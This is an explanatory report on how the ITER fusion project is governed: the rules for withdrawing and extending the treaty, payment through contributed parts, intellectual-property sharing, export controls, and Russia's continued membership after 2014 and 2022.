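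Article 26 does not settle, however, whether a former member must share in cost increases that the Council approves after it leaves. The ITER Organization is supposed to document the details of each withdrawal in consultation with the departing member, which would probably mean a negotiation. No member has withdrawn, so the process is untested.

### How the United Kingdom dropped out

The United Kingdom took part in ITER only through Euratom, so it left without having to give the notice that Article 26 requires. Article 21 applies the ITER Agreement to the territories covered by the Euratom treaty and to states associated with Euratom's fusion programme, which in 2006 were Bulgaria, Romania and Switzerland. Britain owed the ITER Organization no construction share of its own. Europe's share stayed the same, and any settlement was a matter for London and Brussels.

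Britain could have returned as an associated state, as both sides at first intended. But a dispute delayed the arrangement, and by the time it ended the British government had become less keen. In an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*, the government complained that British companies had been unable to compete for ITER contracts for two years. It was already designing a larger national fusion programme in case it could not agree terms with the EU.

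Britain eventually chose that programme. It rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research scheme, but stayed out of Euratom's. According to Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*, Elena Righi, the head of Euratom research, then appeared to call for Britain to rejoin ITER. The government stood by its decision and said it expected private investment in fusion to be more efficient.

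Britain is still outside ITER. Switzerland's return in 2026 suggests that Britain could come back through Euratom if it wanted to. Joining as an eighth member would be harder because Article 23 requires a unanimous Council vote, so any existing member, including Russia, could block it.

### A treaty that ends too soon

The negotiators allowed ten years for construction, 20 for operation and five for de-activation, which add up to the treaty's 35-year term. During de-activation, the ITER Organization is to prepare the reactor for handover to France, which will dismantle it. Construction should now finish in 2034, 27 years after the treaty came into force, but the treaty still expires on 24 October 2042. It reserves the last five years for de-activation unless France agrees to a shorter period, so as things stand, the ITER Organization would have to start shutting the reactor down in October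 2037, about two years before full operation is due to begin.

Europe's domestic agency, Fusion for Energy, has the same problem. According to its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), the EU established it for 35 years from 19 April 2007, so it would close six months before the treaty expires.

Article 24 allows the Council to extend the treaty by up to ten years in total. By October 2034, the Council must set up a special committee, chaired by the Director-General, to examine the state of the reactor and the cost of continuing. The committee has a year to report. The Council must then decide unanimously, by October 2036, whether to extend the treaty. An extension may not change the nature of the ITER Organization's work or the framework for members' financial contributions.

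The members will therefore have to decide before the reactor has done what they built it to do. Research operation is due to begin in 2034, about when the committee has to start work. Full operation is due three years after the deadline for the vote. If the schedule slipped by another three years, the members would have to vote before the reactor had run at all.

Any member could vote against an extension and end the project for everyone. A government that only wanted to stop paying could withdraw and let the others continue, but the power to block an extension gives it something to bargain with, perhaps over matters unrelated to fusion. A veto would also waste the member's own investment, so it is most plausible from a government that has given up on fusion or whose own reactors have overtaken ITER.

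Even a full ten-year extension of the treaty may not be long enough to complete the project. It would keep the treaty in force only until October 2052, with de-activation starting in 2047, while the European Parliament gives 2059 as the new date for completing the whole project. To continue until 2059, the members would have to negotiate a new treaty or amend this one, and all seven would have to ratify any amendment.

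In the same resolution, Parliament warned that members might decline to extend the treaty beyond 2042, and that the decree under which France hosts the reactor could lapse before operations begin. It called for binding commitments on the period after 2042 and on the host state's obligations. The resolution passed by 525 votes to 104, with 116 abstentions, according to Parliament's own summary, but it covered a dozen EU bodies, so the vote is weak evidence of Parliament's views on ITER. Parliament can put pressure on the EU's negotiators, but it has no seat on the ITER Council and cannot bind the other six members.

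Members could also exclude one of their number by letting the treaty expire and negotiating a successor without that member. They would need France's cooperation, because the current treaty provides for France to receive the reactor for dismantling. They would also have to settle what happened to the excluded member's investment. Apart from Article 60, this is the only way to exclude a member without its consent.

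### Does this reward misconduct?

Critics argue that the arrangement protects governments that break international law. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site European Pravda, calls ITER "a sanctions exception that operates in the interests of the aggressor state". It argues that Russia gains access to advanced technology, some with possible military uses, and that the privileges of an international organisation weaken sanctions enforcement. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) asks that such a state's participation at least be open to political debate.

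The argument applies to more than Russia. If a government cannot lose its seat for anything it does outside the project, the fear of losing that seat will not restrain it. The other members also have to keep working with that government, which gives it some respectability.

The argument for having no expulsion clause is that governments would not have invested otherwise. A member spends money for decades and gets most of the scientific benefit at the end. If the others could expel it, they would be most tempted to do so after it had delivered its parts, when they needed it least. Knowing this, a cautious government would hold back its best components or stay out. Governments also quarrel often, and with an expulsion clause, any later quarrel like the one over Iraq could have turned into a fight over membership.

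ITER's history fits this reply but does not prove it. Members have been free to leave since 2017, and none has left. Russia completed its deliveries while under sanctions. But nobody can tell whether the same governments would have signed a treaty that allowed expulsion in extreme cases, such as a war of aggression.

The reply also justifies only part of the protection the treaty gives. A government that pays for part of a reactor needs to know that it will get the results and be able to use them, but this doesn't require a veto over the next Director-General. The treaty lets a member that withdraws keep its licences, so the negotiators were able to separate research rights from membership. They could have let a large majority suspend a member's vote without affecting its access to results. Without such a rule, Russia will have the same veto as everyone else in 2036, when the Council decides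 whether the reactor may keep running.

Suspending a member during construction would have been risky, though. The member could have retaliated by withholding a part that nobody else was making, which would have delayed the rest of the reactor.

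## Why do members pay in parts instead of money?

ITER's members pay for much of the reactor with parts, so a member can hold it up by withholding one. Governments like to pay this way because the money goes to their own manufacturers, who learn to build pieces of a fusion reactor. Paying in parts also makes the members depend on one another. But it has made the reactor harder to put together, and nobody knows the total cost.

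The treaty, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, calls these payments "contributions in kind". They include parts, materials, services and staff on loan from members.

### How a part earns credit

The designers began dividing up the machine before anyone had agreed to build it. By 2001 they had defined about 85 procurement packages, each roughly the size of one industrial contract, according to ITER's *Plant Description Document Chapter 7* (2001). Suppliers had to follow ITER's drawings exactly for some packages, but for others they were given only what the part had to do and designed it themselves.

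Companies and large laboratories in the participating countries estimated what each package would cost them. Wages, prices and exchange rates differed too much for the central design team to average these estimates, so it took world market prices for standard materials, worked out how many hours each job should take, and applied the same labour rates to every country. The rates assumed wages about 20 percent above European ones and 20 percent below Japanese ones. The team expressed the results in ITER units of account. Some conversions were crude. Russia, for instance, had no reliable price index, so the team used American inflation and admitted that this was arbitrary.

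Suppose a steel support needs 1,000 hours of welding, 400 hours of machining and 18 units' worth of steel. The 2001 rates allow 55 units for 1,000 hours of welding and 67 units for 1,000 hours of machining, including overheads and profit, so the support is worth about 100 units. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) puts the unit at €2,082, which makes the support worth about €208,000. A government gets credit for 100 units whether its factory makes the support for €125,000 (60 units) because wages are low or spends €416,000 (200 units) because it ruined the first attempt. In the second case, the government and its contractor must settle between themselves who pays the extra €208,000.

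The ITER Organization updates the unit's euro value every year in line with European consumer prices, so credits keep up with the cost of living but not with the cost of making superconducting magnets. According to the 2001 document, members should not expect their real costs to match the official value.

During the treaty negotiations, the members divided up the packages according to their value in units. The ITER Organization and the domestic agencies then turned the packages into procurement arrangements, which are detailed agreements for a system, component or building. ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* mentions plans for about 140 arrangements, each of which took months to negotiate. By June 2012, the organization and the agencies had signed arrangements covering about 80 percent of the value of all contributions in kind, according to Research Professional News' *80% of Iter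 construction value now under contract* (2012). One of the latest was for an American reflectometer, an instrument that bounces microwaves off the plasma to measure its density. ITER Organization's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, which covers American measuring instruments, lists each item of hardware, including spares. An annex lists a 1984 French government order on quality in nuclear installations among the applicable documents.

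Once both sides have signed, the domestic agency can place orders with industry. China's 14 arrangements led to more than 85 contracts with Chinese companies and laboratories, according to the ITER Organization's *Domestic Agency Procurement Highlights*. The member earns its credit in stages, as the ITER Organization confirms that the work has reached agreed milestones.

The value of a part can change. The ITER Organization's *2020 Annual Report* describes yearly adjustments to credits, some for changes to the project. A member can also hand a job over to the ITER Organization, but the member must pay any difference between the expected cost and the credit. For example, if the ITER Organization expected the €208,000 support to cost €300,000, the member would owe another €92,000 in cash.

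### Nine-tenths of what?

ITER Organization's *Financial Report 2022* records member contributions of €599 million in cash and only €242 million in kind that year. Its *2021 Financial Report* and *2023 Financial Report* show a similar split. ITER, however, says that members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions in kind and pay very little in money.

| Year | Cash | In kind | Share in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
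| 2021 | €531 million | €180 million | 25% |
| 2022 | €599 million | €242 million | 29% |
| 2023 | €541 million | €82 million | 13% |
| 2024 | €386 million | €216 million | 36% |

These years are fairly typical. At the end of 2022, the ITER Organization valued the unfinished machine at €6.9 billion, of which about €2.8 billion, or 40 percent, had come through procurement arrangements.

The nine-tenths figure makes more sense as a share of the reactor's components. CORDIS's *Signing of first procurement arrangement marks ITER project progress*, from the EU's research news service, said that members would provide about 90 percent of the components in kind, and Loarte (2026), in *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security*, used the same wording. But ITER needs much more than components, and assembling them takes a lot of cash. In 2022 the ITER Organization spent €155 million on staff, €118 million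 on services and other running costs, and €316 million on investment of its own.

The accounts also understate what members spend on parts, because they record each part's agreed value rather than its actual cost. If our steel support cost its maker €416,000, it would still appear as €208,000. Parts therefore probably make up a larger share of members' real spending than the table shows, but calculating how much larger would require every member's own figures.

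Payments in cash and in parts overlap somewhat. Domestic agencies pay the ITER Organization to do certain construction jobs on their behalf, outside its normal budget. This work cost €37 million in 2022.

The cash also evens out the members' shares. The value of the parts a member supplies won't exactly match its share of the construction cost, so the ITER Organization asks for more money from members that have delivered less. In 2022 it asked Japan for €44 million and the United States for €78 million, although each has a 9.1 percent share.

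### Money spent at home

ITER explains contributions in kind as a way to prepare each member's scientists and manufacturers for the prototype power reactors that should come next. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* notes that these contributions also do not depend on exchange rates. Neither source mentions the obvious political attraction: a minister can pay for a magnet and point to the factory at home that is making it, instead of sending cash to an international organisation in France and trusting that some of it will come back as orders.

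The 2005 deal over the reactor's site shows how much governments value the manufacturing orders. In return for hosting the reactor, Europe promised Japan part of its own manufacturing work. By the end of 2022, Japan had earned 351,921 units of credit, more than any member except Europe, including 188,100 for work transferred from Europe.

Members still compete for this kind of work. Baseline 2024 calls for 48 more gyrotrons, the microwave generators that heat the plasma. According to the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, Europe's domestic agency has proposed making up to 16 of them in exchange for a lower cash contribution. The agency wants to strengthen European industry in a technology that future reactors will need.

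Several members often make the same component. They had to share some jobs because no single supplier could produce enough superconducting strand or enough of the blocks that line the vessel. The 2001 packages allowed other jobs to be split in case more than one participant wanted them. Six domestic agencies supplied the superconducting cable for the D-shaped magnets around the vessel, and two of them wound it into coils. South Korea and Europe both built sectors of the vacuum vessel.

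Splitting the work among factories spreads experience more widely than a single contract would, though the project's intellectual-property rules determine how much of that experience the other members can use. It also means paying for more than one set of tools, trial pieces and inspections. A single buyer spending its own money would probably have chosen fewer factories.

### The cost of losing a supplier

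Members depend on each other more when they contribute parts than when they contribute cash. If one of the six smaller members stopped paying cash, the others could cover the gap by each paying a tenth more, or about €54 million in total on the 2022 figures. If the same member stopped work on a magnet, the others would need to find a factory that could make it.

Suppose the magnet is worth 20,000 units, or about €42 million, and the member drops out late in construction. NucNet reports that each American module of the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the reactor, took more than two years to make, before testing and shipping. A new supplier would first need a contract, tools and some practice, so four years for a replacement seems reasonable. Suppose a rushed, one-off magnet costs twice the official value, or €83 million. The ITER Organization's staff and running costs came to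 about €272 million in 2022. If half of that amount were wasted in each of the four years, the delay would cost another €544 million. The total would be about €627 million, 15 times the value of the missing part. This doesn't include the cost of keeping seven domestic agencies open for longer.

These assumptions are illustrative, and the delay would be shorter if crews could work around the missing part. Even so, most of the cost comes from the delay, so a fairly cheap part can give its maker a lot of power over the project.

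Paying in parts makes the project and its members depend on each other. A member that dropped out would have a half-finished magnet that fits no other machine, and would still owe its share of the construction cost. Its factories may also need other members' parts. China, for example, supplied clamps and pipes for the ring-shaped magnet that Russia delivered after invading Ukraine.

But this lasts only while members still have something important to deliver. The last of the very large components reached the site in the autumn of 2026. Members still owe equipment, including the extra gyrotrons, but each delivery leaves its maker with less to withhold. Once the reactor is running, the main expenses will be staff, electricity, fuel and maintenance. A member will find it harder to hold up the project by withholding its share of these, because the others can replace that share more easily. So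 paying in parts may help explain why nobody left during construction, but it gives much less reason to expect members to stay together in the 2040s.

### Parts that did not fit

Paying in parts created many more ways for things to go wrong. Every part has to fit its neighbours, which often come from factories on different continents that work for different customers. The treaty makes the Director-General responsible for the quality of components that the domestic agencies order.

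The faults that stopped assembly in 2022, cracked cooling pipes and misshapen vessel sectors, show the difficulty with paying in parts. The three faulty sectors all came from South Korea, since Europe did not deliver its first until October 2024. The ITER Organization had already taken delivery of the parts when specialists reported the faults. Workers had to repair the edges of the sectors by building up metal and machining it to the right shape. They practised on sample pieces first, according to the ITER Organization (2025).

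The faulty components came under three procurement arrangements worth a combined 53,920 units, about €98 million at the time. The ITER Organization did not reduce this figure in its accounts because it had never recorded what the parts actually cost and so could not reliably measure the loss. It also listed the repairs among the bills it might have to pay itself. The rule that the maker bears the extra cost may therefore not hold for faults found after delivery, and all seven members could end up paying for them through the common budget.

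Contributions in kind can't fairly be blamed for all of this. Nobody had built a tokamak vessel of this size before, and a single company with one customer could also have got the welding wrong. But a single buyer could have put its own inspectors in the factory and made the manufacturer answer directly to them. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General just as the findings came out, called for a better "technical quality culture" so that people would report problems earlier in production. This suggests he thought the faults were partly a failure of management.

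### The 2013 assessment and the 2015 reforms

Managers had known for years that the project was hard to control. The treaty provides for outside assessments of ITER's management. The 2013 assessment, led by the American research manager William Madia, was scathing. It found that the ITER Organization lacked the culture of a construction project, a realistic schedule, and had too many senior managers. It also recommended aligning the interests of the organization and the domestic agencies and speeding up the appointment of a new Director-General. The Council held a special session on the findings in February 2014.

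The clash of interests follows from how members earn credit. Suppose the ITER Organization wants to change a pipe to fit better with the next component. The change may save the whole project six months, but the agency that makes the pipe has to pay for it, so it has good reason to refuse or to argue about it for a year. The agency also pays too little for being late, because all seven members share the expense of keeping the site running while it catches up.

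Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in 2015, tried to deal with both problems. He insisted on more authority over technical decisions and set up an Executive Project Board, where he met the heads of the domestic agencies to settle disputes. The members also created a reserve fund to pay for changes that benefited the project as a whole. The fund could pay the agency in the example for altering its pipe. By the end of 2022, Russia and the United States together had earned about €12 million in credit from it for their work.

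The reforms made decisions easier, and the Council adopted a new schedule in 2016. But they left each agency with its own budget and contractors, and they did not prevent the faults of 2022. In 2023, Barabaschi wrote that the 2016 plan had become "increasingly inaccurate over time". He has since pushed for domestic agencies to send more of their experts to the site and has given project leaders there more authority. The faster assembly of 2025 and 2026 suggests that these changes are working, although by then most of the large parts had left the factories and the work depended more on the ITER Organization's own contractors.

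### What Europe pays

Europe's bill is the best evidence of the real cost, because the EU publishes it. In 2001 planners expected the whole reactor to cost €5.9 billion and Europe to pay €2.7 billion of that, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017). In 2010 the EU raised the limit on its share to €6.6 billion.

The €25.8 billion in the European Court of Auditors' 2025 report was up from €21.6 billion a year earlier, both at 2024 prices. The Court attributes most of the increase to Baseline 2024, which requires more cash and more parts from every member. It adds that the earlier figure was far too low because it still relied on the 2016 plan. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also raised prices, but they account for only €246 million at 2008 prices. The Court warned that Euratom and France might not be able to keep paying this much.

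By contrast, Europe's original construction share was about 1.6 million units of account, or €3.4 billion at the 2024 rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the Court's figure includes work that the members have added since 2006. But the gap is so wide that the official values are a poor guide to what the reactor costs.

The other members' costs are even less clear. The ITER Organization estimated that construction would cost about €13 billion by roughly doubling Europe's €6.6 billion, as if European factories were making everything. The same method would now give more than €50 billion. That is probably too high, because some members have cheaper factories and Europe has extra expenses as host. A better estimate would need figures from the other six members, but because they contribute in kind, they don't have to publish any on a common basis.

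This secrecy has helped prevent disputes among members. When a European contractor overspends, India does not get a bill for a share of the overrun, and the Council doesn't have to argue about whose factories are inefficient. But neither the Council nor the members' taxpayers can tell whether each member is getting a fair deal.

### Would they have paid cash?

Supporters of in-kind contributions argue that there would be no reactor without them, because national parliaments would never have voted for a common cash fund of this size. The project's history offers some support for this. During the design years, each party wanted something to show its own taxpayers, and the United States left in 1998 when Congress was cutting spending.

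The members' payment record also fits the argument that governments would rather supply parts than pay cash. At the end of 2022, India owed the ITER Organization €107 million in cash, nearly twice what the organization had asked it for that year. Yet in the same year, Indian manufacturers finished the 665-tonne lid of the cryostat, the huge steel vacuum chamber that surrounds the reactor, so India was clearly able to fund its own factories while falling behind on its cash payments. The United States was €67 million behind at the end of 2021, but had paid nearly all of that a year later. Members have been late with parts too, so these debts do not prove that governments mind paying cash more.

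CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has relied on cash from its member states since the 1950s, so governments can agree to a common fund, at least when they are neighbours and the laboratory has a record of success. ITER had to persuade rivals to pay for a machine that nobody had built before, and they would have been much less likely to agree to pay in cash. But this is a weaker defence of the system that developed, because the members ended up contributing more than €500 million a year in cash from 2021 to 2023. They could probably have agreed to a larger common budget from the start, including a reserve for design changes, and still kept most of the manufacturing at home.

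## Who owns the knowledge ITER produces, and what may members withhold?

Whoever makes an invention while working for ITER owns it, but all members may use it for free in publicly funded fusion research. Companies can keep most of the trade secrets they already had, and governments can hold back anything their export laws restrict. As a result, members share much more about ITER's design than about how to manufacture its parts.

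ITER's seven members generally share inventions made during the project, but not all of the intellectual property that companies brought to it. Supporters sometimes overstate the sharing, as in a slide at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), a course in Trieste, that read "All intellectual property is shared by the seven members". The detailed rules are in the treaty's Annex on Information and Intellectual Property, printed with the treaty in the Official Journal of the European Union.

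### Inventions made for ITER

The annex uses the term "generated intellectual property" for inventions and know-how that people produce while carrying out the ITER Agreement. National law determines whether a company or its government owns an invention, and the owner can patent it in any country. The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent.

The owner must let the other members use the invention for fusion, on terms that depend on the purpose. For publicly funded fusion research, the other members and the ITER Organization get a free licence that the owner cannot revoke. Each member can extend this licence to laboratories and companies on its own territory. For commercial fusion, the owner can charge a fee, but it must offer every member a licence on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. It can revoke a commercial licence only if the user breaks the contract. For uses outside fusion,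 the annex only encourages owners to make deals.

Companies accept these terms when they take on ITER work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Patent Rights* (2025) contains the standard clause for subcontractors in the United States. The October 2025 version still requires American subcontractors to grant the free research licence to all the other members, including Russia and China.

A member that withdraws keeps its duties as well as its licences. If Japan left ITER, Japanese companies would still have to honour the licences they had granted.

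The annex covers know-how only if somebody has documented it, so no licence gives a member access to undocumented skills such as a welder's sense of when a seam is about to go wrong.

### What companies can keep secret

Background intellectual property is intellectual property that a company owned before the ITER Agreement or developed outside it. The company keeps it, but if the company builds it into a part of the reactor, the ITER Organization may need it for repairs. David Campbell, the first chair of the organization's Intellectual Property Board, gave this example in *Safeguarding ITER inventions* (Arnoux, 2011) and said the rules had to create trust with industry.

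If the reactor needs a technique that a company has already patented, the other members get a free research licence, which they can pass on only to research institutes and universities. If the technique is a trade secret, only the ITER Organization gets a free licence. It may use the secret to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep it confidential and pay for any damage caused by misuse.

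Other members have no firm right to a trade secret. The member that supplied the part must use its "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished item, but it does not have to succeed.

| Purpose | Generated intellectual property | Background patents | Background trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing ITER | Free licence | Free licence | Free licence, in confidence |
| Publicly funded fusion research | Free licence | Free licence | Best efforts to sell a licence or the part |
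| Commercial fusion | Licence on terms as good as others get | Best efforts | Best efforts |
| Other uses | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |

(The duties on background intellectual property apply only to what a supplier has built into its ITER work. The free licences also require that the project needs it.)

Under American contracts, a company can supply a part without explaining how it made it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Data* (2025) generally lets a contractor withhold a trade secret if it identifies what it is withholding and provides "form, fit, and function data" instead. For a pump whose seal is made to a secret recipe, this data would cover the pump's size, connections and performance, but not the recipe. If the ITER Organization needed the recipe for repairs, the company would have to let the organization use it in confidence.

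The American terms are stricter than the annex in one respect. They require the company to sell a licence or the part for other members' public research, rather than just make its best efforts to do so. But the US Department of Energy can waive the licence requirement for good cause, even before the company signs the contract.

A company could try to avoid sharing a new invention by claiming it was a secret the company already had before the contract. To prevent this, contractors have to declare their background intellectual property before they win a contract, as *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013) explained. They can change the declaration later only if the ITER Organization agrees, and they can't declare their reports confidential once work has started. Companies still have a reason to declare as much as they can at the outset.

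### Who could use a Japanese magnet joint?

Suppose a Japanese company making magnets for ITER finds a way to join two lengths of superconducting cable so that the joint gives off less heat. The company developed the method under an ITER contract, so the method is generated intellectual property. The company patents it in Japan, China and Russia.

Russia can use the joint for free in a state-funded tokamak and can let a Russian factory make it for that machine. Japan cannot cancel this right, whatever Russia does elsewhere. But the free licence does not cover hospital scanners or commercial power plants.

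A Chinese company that wants the joint for a commercial reactor can get a licence through China's membership, but it may have to pay. If the Japanese company charges its other customers 2 percent of the price of each magnet, it can't charge the Chinese company 3 percent for the same rights. On a €40 million magnet, the fee would be at most €800,000. But the annex sets no maximum fee, and if the Japanese company had no other customers, the two sides would have nothing to compare its fee with.

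The Chinese company might also get the joint for free if it were building a test reactor for a state programme. The annex does not define "publicly sponsored" research, and it is hard to tell what qualifies when governments finance companies, as several do in their national fusion programmes.

A British company has no right to a licence because Britain is outside ITER. The Japanese company could still offer one, under rules on licensing to outsiders that the Council must adopt unanimously. But patents are public and apply only in the countries that grant them, so the British company could read the Japanese patent and make the joint in Britain without paying anyone. The ITER Organization could prevent this by applying for a British patent itself, which the annex allows if the owner chooses not to.

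Now suppose the joint works only if the metal surfaces first get a treatment that the Japanese company developed years earlier for hospital scanners and never published. The ITER Organization may use the treatment to repair its magnets. Russia and China can ask to buy a licence or finished joints, but they might not get either. Russia's free licence would then be worth much less, because its engineers would have to work out the treatment themselves.

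### Peaceful use and export controls

Article 20 of the treaty limits members to peaceful uses of what they get from ITER and forbids them to pass it to outsiders for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose. ITER's cooperation agreement with Canada (ITER Organization, 2020) refers to the peaceful-use commitment and to Canada's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The treaty does not provide for inspections to check that members comply with Article 20. Members agree to consult one another about the article, and any dispute over it would go through the same voluntary procedure as other disputes. Members can also use technology they developed independently however they like, so it could be hard to prove that a military project had used something from ITER.

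Governments therefore rely on export controls to protect sensitive technology. Under Article 20, nothing in the treaty requires a member to transfer material, equipment or technology in breach of its own export-control laws. In *Export Control* (2013), Maas, who handled the subject for the ITER Organization, took this to mean that national laws come first. The White House had made a similar reservation in 1985, when it promised to follow the Western rules on exports to the Soviet bloc.

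Members can therefore share inventions and still keep secrets from one another. A licence allows Russia to use the Japanese joint, and the published patent explains the principle. But Russia might also want the temperatures, pressures and inspection methods that make the joint reliable, and the Japanese company might need an export licence to send them. The Japanese government could refuse that export licence without breaking the treaty.

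Each government writes its own export laws, so it largely decides how much it can withhold. Under the wording of Article 20, a government could even cite those laws to justify not delivering a part it owed the reactor. The Council has a working group on export controls, but Maas noted that it would not interfere with members' own procedures. In 2010 the group was finalising lists of items that might need a licence, according to the ITER Organization's *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*. By the end of 2013 the ITER Organization had issued 20 end-user certificates, which are formal assurances about who will use an item and for what.

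Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) says that published design information is free of US export controls, but that design improvements and production know-how may need a licence. US national laboratories had obtained licences to send technology to the ITER Organization and the other members. The guidance also warned that some members' technical representatives had links to institutions "of concern", and that this meant extra requirements.

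Tritium is especially sensitive because it is also used in nuclear weapons. Hollis and Maynard (2015) reported in *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* that Los Alamos National Laboratory held one licence for ITER work on tritium storage and refrigeration technology and another for analysing the hazards of the tritium plant. Yet in 2007 the US Commerce Department put the system that recovers unburnt fuel from ITER's exhaust in its catch-all category for goods not on the control list, which usually need no licence. The United States thus judges each technology separately, even within the same part of the reactor.

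### How much do members actually share?

One invention that went through this system is a clamp designed by Hyun-Kook Shin, who worked on ITER's electrical converters at South Korea's domestic agency. The clamp let one person assemble each stack of components faster than three people had by hand. ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions* reports that the clamp now has a patent and an entry in the project's intellectual-property database, where other members can find it and request a licence.

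The database had only 33 records at that point, few for a project with so many engineers and suppliers. Some staff and suppliers may not have realised that they had work to declare. The head of the Korean agency said the rules could be very unfamiliar to them, and the agency offered training. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) reports that specialists from the domestic agencies have met every year since 2009 to discuss the database and other matters. Takano expected the number of records to grow.

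No member appears to have publicly accused another of breaking the annex. This is only weak evidence that everyone is satisfied, because members can settle complaints privately.

The most visible complaints have come from private fusion companies, which hardly existed when the members signed the treaty. More than 30 of them attended a workshop at ITER in May 2024, and several said it was hard to get information and worried about wasting money on tests ITER had already done. ITER Organization's *ITER enters a shared-information era* explains that the project has more than a million documents but no adequate central catalogue. Many contain background intellectual property, so somebody has to check them before release.

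The ITER Organization began a programme to help these companies that November. By April 2026 it had shared more than 10,000 documents, according to its *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*. That is about 1 percent of the total, though many of the rest are probably of little use to anyone else. Companies must be based in a member's territory and sign a user agreement, and staff screen each request for export controls and intellectual property. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head, also said in Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026) that a member should nominate the company.

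The geographical limit is not very strict. Science|Business reported that "wholly UK-based companies" would not receive all of ITER's knowledge, which suggests that a branch in a member country could help a company get access. For information from the American part of the project, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accessing ITER Information* counts any company licensed to do business in the United States as American. Such companies still cannot get other companies' background secrets, and anyone who wants export-controlled information must sign a transfer agreement.

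Companies from rival countries can also attend the same technical meetings. Commonwealth Fusion Systems from the United States and ENN from China have both completed the formalities for joining expert groups that coordinate tokamak research among ITER's members.

### Free software and an open handbook

In December 2025 the ITER Organization released its main simulation software, IMAS, for anyone to use, including people in countries outside ITER. It lets researchers simulate and analyse plasmas, and stores the data in a standard format that works for any fusion machine. The release also included established physics models, such as SOLPS-ITER, which simulates the edge of the plasma.

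The Director-General could approve the release of code that the ITER Organization owned, but other institutions owned some of the code and had to give permission. *Release of IMAS infrastructure and physics models as open source* (Pinches, Hoenen and colleagues, 2025) lists the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and Europe's domestic agency among them. The process was slow. Hoenen's *Open sourcing IMAS* dates the first discussions of an open licence to 2019, when users still needed an ITER account and password.

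The project is also publishing a handbook on the reactor's design, the ITER Engineering Basis Handbook (originally the ITER Design Handbook). The first volume covers the project's origins and design, and the second describes the plant's systems. The ITER Organization expected to release the first volume by the end of 2025, but in the spring of 2026 only the initial chapters were available. At that point it planned to publish all the chapters by the end of 2026.

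The ITER Organization's *ITER Design Handbook* gives the reasons for major design decisions. It is also meant to record "know-how-not", or what engineers learned from approaches they abandoned. This could save another reactor team years of work, because researchers tend to publish their successes rather than their failures. But a design handbook can't replace a manufacturer's production secrets, so a team that wanted to copy ITER's magnets would still have a lot to learn.

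### Does ITER help members' rivals?

Like European Pravda, DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy organisation, says Russia could put ITER technology to military use, but it names no weapon or military programme that has benefited. There may still be such cases, because a government would hide them. But the treaty lets other members withhold their most sensitive technology, and Russia has made nuclear weapons for decades, so it hardly needs ITER to learn how to handle tritium.

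Superconductors are a useful test of the charge, because Russia and China both make them for the reactor. For one test coil, Russia produced thin niobium-titanium strands and bundled 1,440 of them into a cable. European manufacturers then put the cable in a steel jacket and wound the coil. The coil ran stably at 52,000 amperes, according to World Nuclear News' *Iter conductor certified for use*. In this case, Europe received advanced components from Russia. Each side needed to know the size and performance of the other's product, but neither had to teach the other how to make it.

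Russian factories still gained experience from the work, as did factories elsewhere. In ITER Organization's *How niobium-tin came out of the niche*, the president of JASTEC, a Japanese maker of niobium-tin superconductors, said that ITER contracts accounted for half of the company's production. An order that large pays for equipment and practice that a company can use for other customers. Superconducting magnets have many civilian uses, including hospital scanners and particle accelerators.

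The commercial concern is better founded, especially in China's case. In Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), Bécoulet said that China had started with tiny laboratories and very little know-how and was now one of the world's leaders in fusion. He called its role in ITER's superconductors, cables and magnets fundamental. He was speaking to Chinese state media about an important contributor to his own project, so he had little reason to be critical. But China also helps lead the consortium assembling the reactor, which supports his view of its abilities.

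It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from ITER. Bécoulet credits China's heavy investment, its training of scientists, and international cooperation. China would probably have built up a fusion industry anyway, though perhaps more slowly. ITER gave Chinese factories demanding specifications to meet and Chinese engineers regular contact with foreign experts. China can also use inventions generated by the project for free in its public research.

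The other members accepted much of this risk when they gave China a share of the manufacturing, because Chinese engineers will keep what they have learned from making the parts. Members can still refuse to export a sensitive process.

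## How did Russia stay in after 2014 and 2022?

Russia stayed in ITER because it wanted to, and because the governments that sanctioned it allowed work on the project to continue. In April 2022 the EU exempted ITER by name from one of its new bans, and companies could apply for permits under most of the others. Russia kept delivering parts, although its largest magnet left port about six months late. By 2026 the ITER Organization was doing more with Russia than the treaty requires.

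### The meeting that moved in 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, three months before the ITER Council was due to meet in St Petersburg. On 30 April Osamu Motojima, then Director-General, wrote to the Council's members that he was worried about the political effects on ITER, which "should remain neutral, staying outside of the world political loops". By 15 May the members had agreed to meet at the project's headquarters in France instead.

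Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council* attributed the change to American sanctions. Michel Claessens, ITER's spokesman, said only that US delegates would have difficulty travelling to Russia. All seven delegations accepted the move. Claessens said the Russian hosts were disappointed but agreed that the Council could not meet without the United States.

This was a small concession. Russia lost some prestige as a host but kept its vote and its manufacturing work. After 2022 the members dealt with larger problems in much the same way, by changing practical arrangements without changing the membership.

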